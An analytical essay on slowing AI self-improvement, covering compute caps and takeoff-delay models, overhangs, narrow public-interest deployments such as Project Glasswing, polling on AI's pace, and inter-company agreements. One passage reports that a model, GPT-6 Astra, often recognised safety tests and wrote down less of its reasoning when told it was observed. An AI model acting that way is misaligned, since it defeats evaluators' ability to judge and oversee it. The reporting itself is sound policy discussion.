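A compute limit would be much less effective if the acceleration of AI progress had become self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues even when outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute, stop growing. By this definition, AI could automate all of its own research without causing a self-sustaining acceleration, because the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

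They reduce the condition to three effects that have to multiply to more than 1:

1. How much algorithms improve when research effort grows. They put this at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year.
2. How much research effort grows when models become more capable.
3. How much more capable models become when algorithms improve. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points.

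The second effect must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Nobody has measured that effect directly, so Cunningham and colleagues use a rough substitute. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up programmers at all. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). This is below the threshold, and the true figure is probably lower, since people tend to overestimate their own speed-up and their labour is only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself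 but seems to be strengthening.

I would not lean on the gap between 9% and 15%, as the threshold moves a lot with its inputs.

Another estimate in the paper is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. Outsiders cannot easily tell which estimate is closer, because they have had little data on training compute since 2024. The paper also came out before METR reported its October findings at Anthropic. Staff there claimed a 12-fold productivity gain, which would exceed 15% a point only if their newest model scored less than about 18 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR gave those claims very little weight.

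Because the calculation is so rough, Cunningham and colleagues also list other evidence. They cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by Claude and by human researchers as evidence for acceleration. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. They also cite widely varying forecasts. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute (chips and better algorithms combined) would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%.

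AI research might not accelerate, because compute could be scarce and AI may soon exhaust the easy improvements. Suppose two parts of training each account for half of its cost, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total cost falls from 1 to 0.55, so training becomes only 1.8 times as efficient, and further work on the same part can never make it twice as efficient. Efficiency would rise quickly and then level off unless AI also learned to improve the other part. Much algorithmic progress may also come from better data, which is not always easy to get.

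Progress might accelerate only on tasks that are easy to check, such as optimising code, while abilities like judgement improve slowly. This would be a problem for a compute limit, because the capability index could rise quickly and trigger stricter rules while AI systems were still poor at much of the work that people worry about.

### Revenue that buys more chips

Cunningham and colleagues also model the slower economic loop, in which revenue from better models pays for the chips and data used to build the next ones. This loop works even if AI doesn't help with research. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, although investors still fund most of their spending.

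A cap on the share of compute used for research weakens the research loop, but it could strengthen the loop in which revenue from customers buys more chips. In Larsen and Dean's example, the company uses about 2.7 times as much compute to serve customers as before. If customers paid for all of it, the company could buy many more chips and use some of them for research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares such a cap to environmental rules that limit pollution per unit of output, which can lead firms to produce more.

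A percentage cap could also slow growth in the total number of chips, because customers may pay less for models that improve slowly and investors betting on rapid progress may put in less money. Local opposition already limits this growth. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A regulator that sets a percentage cap also has to track the total number of chips, because the cap may change it.

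### A model of the takeoff period

Estimating how many months of delay a smaller research share would cause requires a model of how research speeds up. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses the same model in three papers from November 2026. The other two are *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), about pauses between countries, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), about competition between companies. Because the three papers share a model, they do not confirm each other's results.

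The model has three components: compute, capability and safety knowledge. Compute doubles every six months. Capability, F, runs from 0, when AI automates software engineering, to 1, when it surpasses top human experts. Safety knowledge reduces the danger at each level of capability but has no effect on speed, so the delays below do not depend on it. Capability grows at the rate

F′ = φ(F) × (xK)^0.5

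where K is the company's total compute and x is the share for capabilities research. The factor φ represents the help that AI gives to research, and it rises tenfold over the takeoff period. The exponent of 0.5 means that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. It is a simple way to represent the bottleneck, and Gan assumes it rather than estimating it.

At full speed, a company puts 50% of its compute into capabilities research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. The takeoff period then lasts 18 months, a figure Gan takes from AI Futures Project. AI takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and only 3 months to cover the second, because by the end research runs 28 times as fast as at the start.

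If the company holds its research share at x instead of 50%, the takeoff period lasts T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50%/x) × (2^1.5 − 1)

Cutting the share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 22.1, and cutting it to 7.7% lengthens the period to 30 months. The delay is much smaller than the cut because compute keeps growing, so a slower company reaches each later level with more chips than it would have had at full speed.

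By the same formula, a fixed limit on research's share of compute must be very tight to gain several years. In Gan's paper on competition, three racing companies finish in 18 months, but they would take 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint interests. To achieve that delay with a fixed share, the companies would have to cut research to roughly 0.06% of their compute, which is close to a pause.

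### How much time a 15 percent cap gains

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, assuming the cap starts on time, in January 2027. The 64% research share in their example is illustrative, and a company that began at 40% would lose much less. They think a year is probably too short and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

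Gan's formula gives a similar answer, assuming a full-speed share of 64%. Cutting that share to 15% lengthens the takeoff period by nine months, from 18 to 27. The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because Gan took the 18-month figure from the same group and the two estimates start counting at different points. The delay also depends on the formula's exponent. With the full-speed period still at 18 months, an exponent of 0.25 gives a delay of less than 6 months, and an exponent of 1, which makes research speed proportional to compute, gives just under 12.

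Most of this delay comes early. With the 15% cap and an exponent of 0.5, AI reaches the middle of the capability scale more than eight months late. It then covers the second half in 3.6 months instead of 2.9, so people would get more time before the fastest part of the takeoff but very little more during it.

The following illustrative calculation shows why even a severe cap gains limited time. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, and the cap cuts its research share from 64% to 15%. Its research compute falls from 64,000 chips to 15,000, or by a factor of about 4.3. If the company's total grows 2.5-fold a year, its research compute recovers as follows:

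| Years after the cap starts | Total chips | Research chips at 15% | Research chips at 64% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 15,000 | 64,000 |
| 1 | 250,000 | 37,500 | 160,000 |
| 1.6 | about 427,000 | 64,000 | about 273,000 |
| 2 | 625,000 | 93,750 | 400,000 |

After about 1.6 years (ln 4.27 ÷ ln 2.5), the company is back to 64,000 research chips. Its research compute grows as fast as before, but the cap still slows the company because it has only a quarter of the research chips it would have had without the cap.

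The delay is also at most 1.6 years, as long as the percentage stays fixed and the number of chips keeps growing. Even if the company did no capabilities research for 1.6 years, it could then follow its original path with its original number of research chips and finish 1.6 years late. Any research it did in the meantime could only shorten the delay. To hold research at 15,000 chips, a regulator would have to lower the cap from 15% to 6% after one year and 2.4% after two.

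How long a compute limit delays research depends on how fast the company gets chips. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and at that rate recovery takes 1.2 years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the growth of OpenAI's compute at about 2.2-fold a year, which would lengthen recovery to 1.8 years. Epoch AI expects growth to slow because each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using it. If growth does slow, the same limit would delay research for longer.

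ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that companies that give up a large share of their chips fall behind by less than the size of the cut suggests, because each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. A rough calculation from the economics paper's figures suggests that cutting a training run's compute by a factor of 4.3, or about three-quarters, with the same algorithms would lower the model's score on the Epoch index by about 9 points. That is a substantial loss, a little over half of the gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8, but far less than three-quarters of the company's total progress.

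A lasting slowdown in compute growth could slow AI progress much more than a one-time cut in compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied how compute affects a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. The paper argues that time horizons must therefore grow in proportion to compute growth, partly because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. If compute grew half as fast, a time horizon that had doubled every four months would double every eight months.

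The researchers tested part of the theory on two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and the slope was about the same in both. They then applied the theory to OpenAI's own compute forecasts and projected that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests.

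The seven-year estimate is so much longer than the others because the slowdown in growth continues year after year, whereas a fixed share lowers the level of research compute once. The estimate also relies on the strong assumption that capability growth is proportional to compute growth. Two trends can both be steady without one causing the other, and the number of researchers also grew over those years. METR has since found that capability at Anthropic began to grow nearly twice as fast without a matching rise in the growth of training compute, which does not fit a strictly proportional relationship. Faster growth in compute for experiments or AI agents might explain part of the difference.

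The estimates side by side:

| Source | Limit | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Larsen and Dean | 15% cap from January 2027 | about 12 months |
| Gan's formula | research share cut from 64% to 15% | about 9 months |
| Gan | research share cut from 50% to 25% | about 4 months |
| Gan | research share cut from 50% to 7.7% | 12 months |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | slower growth of OpenAI's compute | 7 years, for month-long tasks |

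For a severe but fixed cap on research compute, a delay of six to eighteen months seems a reasonable estimate. To delay progress by several years, a government would probably have to limit how fast research compute grows. It could do that by tightening the cap every year or by restricting new data centres, which *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* lists as an option.

### What happens when the limit ends

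Companies could make up part of the lost time once a limit ended. If their supply of chips kept growing during the limit, they could return those chips to research and progress faster than ever before. Researchers call this an overhang.

In Gan's model, a company that pauses capabilities research for a year at the start of the takeoff period finishes only about five months late. It resumes with four times the compute, which doubles its research speed, and completes the work in 11 months instead of 18. A year's pause at the middle of the capability scale causes a longer delay, about ten and a half months, because the company has less work left in which to make up time. But it then covers the second half of the scale in about six weeks instead of three months.

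A temporary cap has the same problem. If a 15% cap began at the start of the takeoff period and ended after a year, the company would finish only about three months late, compared with nine if the cap stayed, because the capped year would fall when progress was slowest anyway.

When a compute limit ends, a company can immediately restart research on chips that sat idle. It may have promised chips that were serving customers for months ahead, and taking them back costs revenue. But that revenue helps pay for more chips, while idle chips earn nothing and discourage the company from buying more. A company that redirects its chips to customers during the limit could therefore restart research more slowly but have more compute when it does.

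Ideas stored up during the limit could make the restart even faster. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme version of Gundlach's finding, in which capability equals the smaller of T × A and T × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Suppose T is 10 and researchers have raised A to 100 during the limit. Capability is 10 × 10 = 100, because the company lacks the compute to exploit its better algorithms. If the limit ends and T rises to 40, capability rises to 40 × 40 = 1,600, a 16-fold gain from four times the compute, without any new ideas.

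*Cruxes for overhang* includes a similar argument about efficiency. Companies with plenty of chips have little reason to look for hard-to-find ways to save compute. A limit would give them a reason, and any methods they found that also worked at large scale would make later models more capable than they would otherwise have been.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives reasons to doubt that progress would catch up fully. Impressive systems attract researchers to the field, so a period with fewer such systems would leave less talent for the restart. There would probably be less money too. Gan's model leaves out these effects, because compute in it keeps doubling every six months whatever the company does. If a cap slowed the purchase of chips, the overhang would be smaller and more of the delay would last.

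Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if one party broke an international agreement after a long pause, the resulting intelligence explosion might be over within days, before others had detected it. Gan's figures imply much slower progress, but they are for a one-year pause, and a longer one would let more unused chips and ideas accumulate.

A regulator could soften the restart by raising the cap gradually, but this would take years. If it raised the research share from 15% back to 64% over one year, while the company's chips grew 2.5-fold, research compute would rise almost 11-fold that year. If it spread the change over three years, research compute would rise about fourfold a year, still faster than the 2.5-fold annual growth before the cap.

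## Narrow public-interest deployments and public consent

If a regulator raised a compute cap gradually over three years, at least one newly elected Congress would have to leave the plan in place. Limits on AI therefore need public support to last, and voters may turn against them if they notice only the benefits they are missing. One proposed remedy is to deploy a capable model for a few purposes most people value, such as medicine, while delaying all other uses.

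### What counts as a narrow public-interest deployment

In a narrow public-interest deployment, a company offers a capable model to vetted users for a specific purpose, such as medical research, vaccine work or defending software, while holding back general release, the training of stronger models, or both. The company might check users' identities, write the permitted purpose into a contract, adjust its classifiers to allow requests they would normally block, and keep records so it can withdraw access from anyone who uses the model for other purposes.

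A narrow public-interest deployment uses a general model for a narrow purpose. In a vaccine laboratory, the model could also write a computer virus or plan a training run, so restrictions have to limit it to vaccine work. A narrow model such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not need restrictions to keep it out of AI research because it cannot do that work.

Companies also give large customers ordinary early access, to find faults and win orders. Those customers can use the model for anything, and general release usually follows on schedule. This commercial access can overlap with public-interest deployment. A bank that gets a model early to look for security holes in its own software protects its depositors, but it is also a valuable customer. A useful test is whether a hospital or volunteer software project that could not pay would have got the same access.

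The argument for these deployments has three premises:

1. People should see benefits from AI during a slowdown.
2. If they see benefits and have a say in the decision, they will support restraint for longer.
3. Bounded uses add little to self-improvement, so they do not undo the slowdown.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

The two best-known cases involve cyber defence. A model that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders, so defenders who get it first can repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable model.

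In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to only a few dozen organisations, including large technology companies and maintainers of open-source software. They could use it to find and repair software flaws through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said at the launch that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June.

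Finding a software flaw protects users only once someone repairs it. Suppose attackers could exploit 1,000 flaws, and vetted organisations can repair 50 a week. A 16-week head start would give them time to repair 800. But if only 600 of the flaws are in software those organisations maintain, they will finish after 12 weeks, and the other 400 will remain however long the model stays restricted. Giving more maintainers access would then do more good than extending the head start.

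Defenders' head start ends when attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere. Leicht worries that defenders could still be struggling to cope with Mythos when an open-source equivalent comes out. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, based on release dates, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by ChinaTalk. The head start will therefore probably last months rather than years.

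OpenAI released most of GPT-6 Astra's abilities but restricted its advanced cyber capabilities. *GPT-6 Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) announced access for selected organisations first and for paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, September 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to expand access, with looser cyber safeguards, through a programme called Daybreak.

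Only the cyber part of Astra's release fits the definition, because the model's general release was barely delayed. Restricting hacking requests also does little to stop a model that misbehaves on its own. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a safety test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe.

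### Whether bounded uses leave self-improvement alone

A vaccine laboratory's requests to a model contribute almost nothing to the next model unless the AI company trains on them. But the company's own staff may use the same model without the limits of a narrow deployment, as Anthropic's engineers did with Mythos Preview.

ChinaTalk argues for this reason that holding models back from release "isn't pacing". Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, adds that blocking dangerous deployments does not stop thieves from taking a company's algorithmic discoveries. Blocking them may also slow progress too late, and by less than expected.

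These deployments also use little compute. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips, 64,000 of them in capabilities research, gives 2,000 to vetted medical and security users. If those chips come from ordinary customer service, research continues at full speed. If they come from research, research slows by less than 2%, assuming, as Gan does, that quadrupling compute doubles research speed.

Narrow deployment therefore needs a separate limit on what the company does internally. Narrow deployment would work well with a waiting period, since hospitals and software maintainers could use a new model while the company's own researchers waited.

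The choice of purpose also matters because some purposes require skills closer to AI research than others. AI research is mostly software work, as ChinaTalk points out, and writing exploits is also coding. Software defence, the purpose in both cases above, is therefore unusually close to the skills that speed up self-improvement. Training a model to be better at it would probably also make the model a better AI researcher. Vaccine work is further removed, although biologists also use models to write code.

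### What people lose while a model waits

The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion from September, covered the potential loss of cancer cures from an eighteen-month pause.

Rodriguez replies that even if companies stopped building stronger models tomorrow, people could keep using today's, which could still transform science and medicine. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a slowdown means switching off ChatGPT, but it is less convincing about treatments that only a stronger model could help find.

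A narrow deployment can preserve much of the public benefit of a withheld model, but only if the model has already been trained. Suppose a finished model would lead to treatments that save 10,000 lives a year. Withholding it for six months delays the treatments by six months, and 5,000 people die whom they would have saved. If vetted laboratories would have done 80% of the useful research under a full release, giving them access reduces those deaths to 1,000. If a compute limit instead delays the model's training by six months, the laboratories have no model to use, and all 5,000 people die.

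These losses have to be weighed against the harm that a slowdown prevents. Andreessen compares resistance to AI with Britain's "red flag" laws, which required a man with a flag to walk ahead of motor vehicles. Crooked Timber's *The red flag (not that one)* (2026) replies that the laws were a response to steam traction engines, and that Parliament dropped the flag in 1878, before Karl Benz built the first petrol car. Britain later abolished its speed limits for cars, and in 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people. The next year it introduced and enforced a 30 mph limit in built-up areas, and deaths fell by more than 10% in the first year.

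The example shows that slowing a technology can save lives, but it doesn't show that slowing AI would. Britain had counted thousands of deaths before it acted. Advocates of slowing AI want to act before any comparable count exists, so they have to rely on forecasts of harm.

### Diffusion and resilience

The Institute for Progress would go well beyond a few vetted programmes. Once a risk threshold is reached, its plan would move compute and staff to support wider use of the abilities AI already has (diffusion) and society's ability to withstand what new models can do (resilience).

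The argument for diffusion is that the best researchers and chips are scarce, so a company that uses more of them to improve its internal models has fewer for applied tools such as AlphaFold, which might spread the benefits of AI more widely.

Resilience matters because attackers may gain from a new model before defenders can respond. A model might help someone design a virus in weeks, while a countermeasure takes much longer. Faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare. The institute wants the National Security Agency and three other federal bodies to invest further in cybersecurity. It wants Congress, the White House science office and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to invest in biosecurity. Giving software maintainers early access to a model like Mythos also supports resilience.

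Much of this would be worth doing even if self-improvement never became fast, because hospitals already suffer cyberattacks and epidemics already happen. The institute made usefulness in either case one of its criteria for near-term policy. Resilience is therefore easier to defend than a cap on research, which would have little benefit if self-improvement stayed slow.

Diffusion is harder to reconcile with narrow deployment because it widens access. The institute warns that a growing gap between a company's internal models and the public's could give the company great economic power, or an advantage in cyber operations and persuasion. A long narrow deployment would widen that gap if staff could use the model freely. A compromise would be to make older models as widely available as possible and restrict only the newest.

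### What polls on the speed of AI measure

*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported an Associated Press-NORC poll in October in which 64% of respondents described the pace of AI's development as "too fast", 27% as "about right" and 8% as "too slow".

Other pollsters have used slightly different questions. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) also offered "not sure" as an answer. In early May, YouGov (2026) asked about AI's advancement. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported a January poll that asked registered voters about the use of AI rather than its development.

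| Poll, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October (Los Angeles Times) | 64% | 27% | 8% | |
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, May | 71% | | 2% | |
| Fox News, January | about 60% | about 30% | 6% | |

Most people who answered "not sure" in Pew's poll seem to be people who would otherwise have said "about right" or "too slow", since the share who said "too quickly" was almost the same as in the AP-NORC poll. The polls were months apart, so this is only weak evidence, but people who think AI is moving too fast may hold that opinion more firmly than others hold theirs.

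Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% of voters already preferred to slow AI down in July 2023, while 8% preferred to speed it up. The survey was done for a think tank that favours caution. Few of those voters were probably thinking about AI helping to build its successors, so the 2026 polls do not show that the public has considered self-improvement and decided against it.

The differences between groups are less consistent. AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought development was too fast, whereas YouGov had found 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans around the start of June. Between the two polls, President Trump came out against slowing down, which may have influenced Republicans, but the questions also differed. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, and Fox News found the reverse.

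Someone who answers "too fast" might want a waiting period, a ban on data centres, or only protection for their job. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* found that voters lean towards economic disruption as the greater worry when they have to choose between it and AI escaping human control. A 60-day wait before using a model for AI research would do little for a truck driver who fears losing his job.

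An answer of "too fast" also doesn't show what people would give up for a slower pace. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports a poll that did include a trade-off, in which 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 23% preferred rapid progress despite possible errors. But almost anyone would rather get something right, and support for going slower might well have been lower if the question had mentioned delayed cures or a smaller lead over China.

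A pollster could test more directly whether visible benefits make restraint more acceptable. They could describe the same 60-to-90-day wait to two randomly assigned groups, tell only one that hospitals would have the new model in the meantime, and compare support. With 1,000 people per group, a difference of more than about four points would be unlikely to be due to chance.

Existing polls give some reason to expect a modest effect. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 71% thought AI companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, but 78% thought they were trying to give themselves more power, and 78% thought they were trying to replace human workers. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had found that Americans expected AI to benefit medicine. So a vaccine programme would mostly confirm what people already believe and do little to reduce their distrust.

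That distrust is partly about who benefits from AI. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* describes YouGov findings that people expect AI to benefit high earners and technology companies and to put low-paid workers at risk. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. People might therefore care more about having a say in the decision than about another medical success.

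But people do not trust the government much either. About four in ten in the AP-NORC poll trust neither party on AI, and 63% in the Fox News poll lack confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate it. The Institute for Progress still argues that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy and power to coordinate a large shift of resources. Voters can at least remove those leaders, but they cannot remove the head of a company.

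### Kinds of pacing and their coalitions

In *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes how two groups that had distrusted each other came together in the summer of 2026: people angry about data centres and the companies that build them, and people worried about AI escaping control. The Hugging Face attack made loss of control a concrete worry for many more people. Supporters now range from Senator Bernie Sanders on the left to the broadcaster Tucker Carlson on the right.

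A coalition this broad can agree that AI is moving too fast without agreeing on a remedy. If companies moved chips from research to serving customers, they would still need as many data centres. People would also start using AI faster, and six in ten voters in the Fox News poll think that is already happening too fast.

Leicht thinks the politics will stay confused until people specify what they mean by pacing. He first separates pacing from safety legislation. Someone could want strict safety standards but no limit on speed, or oppose most safety rules and still want slower progress so that defenders and institutions have time to react.

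He then distinguishes three kinds of pacing, which he thinks a lasting system would have to combine in sequence:

- Input limits reduce the resources, such as compute, that go into making AI better.
- Safety gates require a developer to meet safety standards before it goes further.
- Speed limits allow only a certain amount of progress in a given period.

Input limits and gates are likely to attract different supporters. The limits appeal even to people who want AI to spread quickly, such as Zuckerberg and Sacks, while Amodei and Altman have both asked for gates.

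A speed limit on AI self-improvement might appeal to conservatives who worry about social upheaval. In *Society Is Not Software*, Littlejohn invokes the eighteenth-century thinker Edmund Burke, who held that the innovator bears the burden of proof because institutions are easier to break than to repair. Littlejohn objects to companies releasing models to everyone and fixing the problems afterwards, which he sees as experimenting on all of society. A narrow deployment would at least expose fewer people to those problems.

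Leicht also makes a case for pacing to people who want rapid progress. He argues that they should most fear a crackdown close to nationalisation, which he thinks is most likely if AI moves so fast that politicians panic. Politicians might then shut down a laboratory or two, or ban all new models. The Institute for Progress similarly warns against bans on new data centres, which would slow AI research but also take away computing power that could help with other problems.

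Voters have already had some say on data centres. The publisher's introduction to Littlejohn's essay takes the results of November's referenda as a sign that voters want a slowdown. That may be right, but people can also oppose a data centre because of noise, water use or electricity prices.

Support for pacing has not yet become an agreed rule. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) say that companies would first have to agree on what pacing means and how to check compliance. The government would then have to remove legal barriers and bind any company that refused to join. In September, they thought Congress was unlikely to act in time.

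### Who gets access, and whose interest it serves

In both cyber cases, the companies decided who got access. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) objects to self-regulation in general. He argues that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be aligned, and notes that those concerns did not lead him to delay Anthropic's stock-market launch. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues, as Le Pogam does, that pacing would help incumbents shut out newcomers. Vetted access could have a similar effect if a company gave its partners a strong model while their competitors had to wait.

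Amodei defends Anthropic by saying it has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not. If Amodei's account is right, delaying Mythos for months looks like a real sacrifice, but it does not prove that Anthropic chose the right recipients.

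A public body, rather than the companies, could select applicants using published criteria and allow those it rejects to appeal. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be an obvious candidate, but the ModelTalk discussion puts its budget at $10 million, and the Institute for Progress thinks it needs at least $84 million a year for its other work alone. It might be easier for the companies to vet applicants and the center to review refusals.

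The "public interest" label could also become a cover for seeking military advantage. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, counts greater compute as an American strength because it can run more AI workers across the economy and, if needed, the military. Similarly, an agency that learns of a software flaw can help repair it or keep it for spying. The Institute for Progress would give a role in cyber defence to the National Security Agency, which also collects foreign intelligence. Requiring every vetted user to report flaws to the software's maintainers within, say, 90 days would keep defensive access closer to its stated purpose.

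A competitor can also extract general ability through narrow access by training its own model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. ChinaTalk reports that in February Anthropic disclosed about 16 million exchanges by Chinese companies, including 13 million in a MiniMax campaign focused on coding agents. In September, an Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges targeted software engineering and long tasks.

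Anthropic says its new safeguards, which include hiding the model's full reasoning, have reduced the data that such campaigns collect by 90 to 99%. A campaign the size of Alibaba's would still collect about 15 million exchanges after a 90% reduction, nearly as many as Anthropic disclosed in February, and 1.5 million after a 99% reduction. Hiding the reasoning works less well for coding, because the customer can still see which files the model edits and which tests it runs.

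Restricting a model to a few dozen vetted organisations should reduce the leak much further, since resellers could no longer just open accounts. ChinaTalk estimates that if American companies held back their models for six extra months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from. But any vetted organisation could have a careless contractor or a stolen password, and software defenders need the same coding ability that competitors most want to copy. Medical access would give away less, provided the laboratory's account could not also be used as a general coding assistant.

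## Agreements between companies and between states

A company that slows down alone takes on all of the disadvantage, while much of the benefit goes to others. If its competitors accept the same limit, no company falls behind. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* open letter, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. The Decoder reports that the signatories included Amodei, four other Anthropic co-founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. According to the letter, every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

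### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, and both end up worse off. Here is a version with invented payoffs, A's first:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

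If B slows, A gets 3 for slowing too and 4 for racing. If B races, A gets 0 for slowing and 1 for racing. A therefore races either way, and so does B. Each gets 1, but would get 3 if both slowed.

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published a letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. Felstead writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused because none could be confident that the others would follow. Felstead quotes Anthropic as saying in June 2026 that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

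Verification makes cheating less attractive. Suppose A and B agree to slow down, and A has probability p of catching B cheating early enough to resume racing, which gives both a payoff of 1. B's expected payoff from cheating is then 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. When p exceeds one third, this is less than the 3 B would get by complying. Inspectors could therefore miss some violations and still deter cheating, as long as they caught the others before the cheater had won.

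A wide lead has a similar effect on the leader. If A is far ahead, it can slow for a while and still be in front, so slowing while B races might be worth 2 instead of 0. Racing while B slows might be worth only 2.5, because A would have won anyway and racing adds danger. A then does better by slowing, whatever B does. Once B gets close, the original payoffs apply again.

The table also assumes that winning the race benefits the winner. Someone who thinks uncontrolled AI would probably destroy the winner as well might put the payoff for racing alone at 2. Then A would prefer to slow if it expected B to slow, and would race only out of fear that B was racing. Verification would mostly serve to reassure each side that the other was slowing, which is much easier than stopping a determined cheat. People who disagree about whether agreements can work often disagree about this payoff.

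### Common limits and pooled compute

Parties that agree to share the burden of limiting compute could keep separate projects and accept a common limit, such as the same cap on the share of chips each uses for research. Or they could pool their chips in one joint project and stop competing at the frontier.

Pooling chips in a joint project does not by itself slow AI self-improvement. If two companies with 100,000 chips each agree to use at most 19% of them for research, each has 19,000 research chips. A joint project with the same cap would have 38,000, and could train a model with twice the compute that either company could use alone. The project would need its own limit, which would be easier to keep because it would have no rival.

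Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) in 2023. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would jointly support it, share its benefits and ban all other advanced AI development, but narrow models would remain legal. The proposal leaves open how states would agree on the ban.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reject joint development, along with several other plans, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. They object that nobody knows how to align such a system, and that an international body would not know either. In 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought considered merging the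 Western projects into one and leaned against it, mainly because it would concentrate so much power.

A joint project would also have to give its members access to each other's best methods. If it broke up, every member would leave with those methods, and they would start competing again more evenly matched than before. Most recent proposals are instead for common limits on separate projects.

### Pachocki's common limits

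*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) gives the fullest version of OpenAI's proposal for limits that every developer would accept. Pachocki wants companies to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He published OpenAI's own scores even though this lets competitors see where the company stands.

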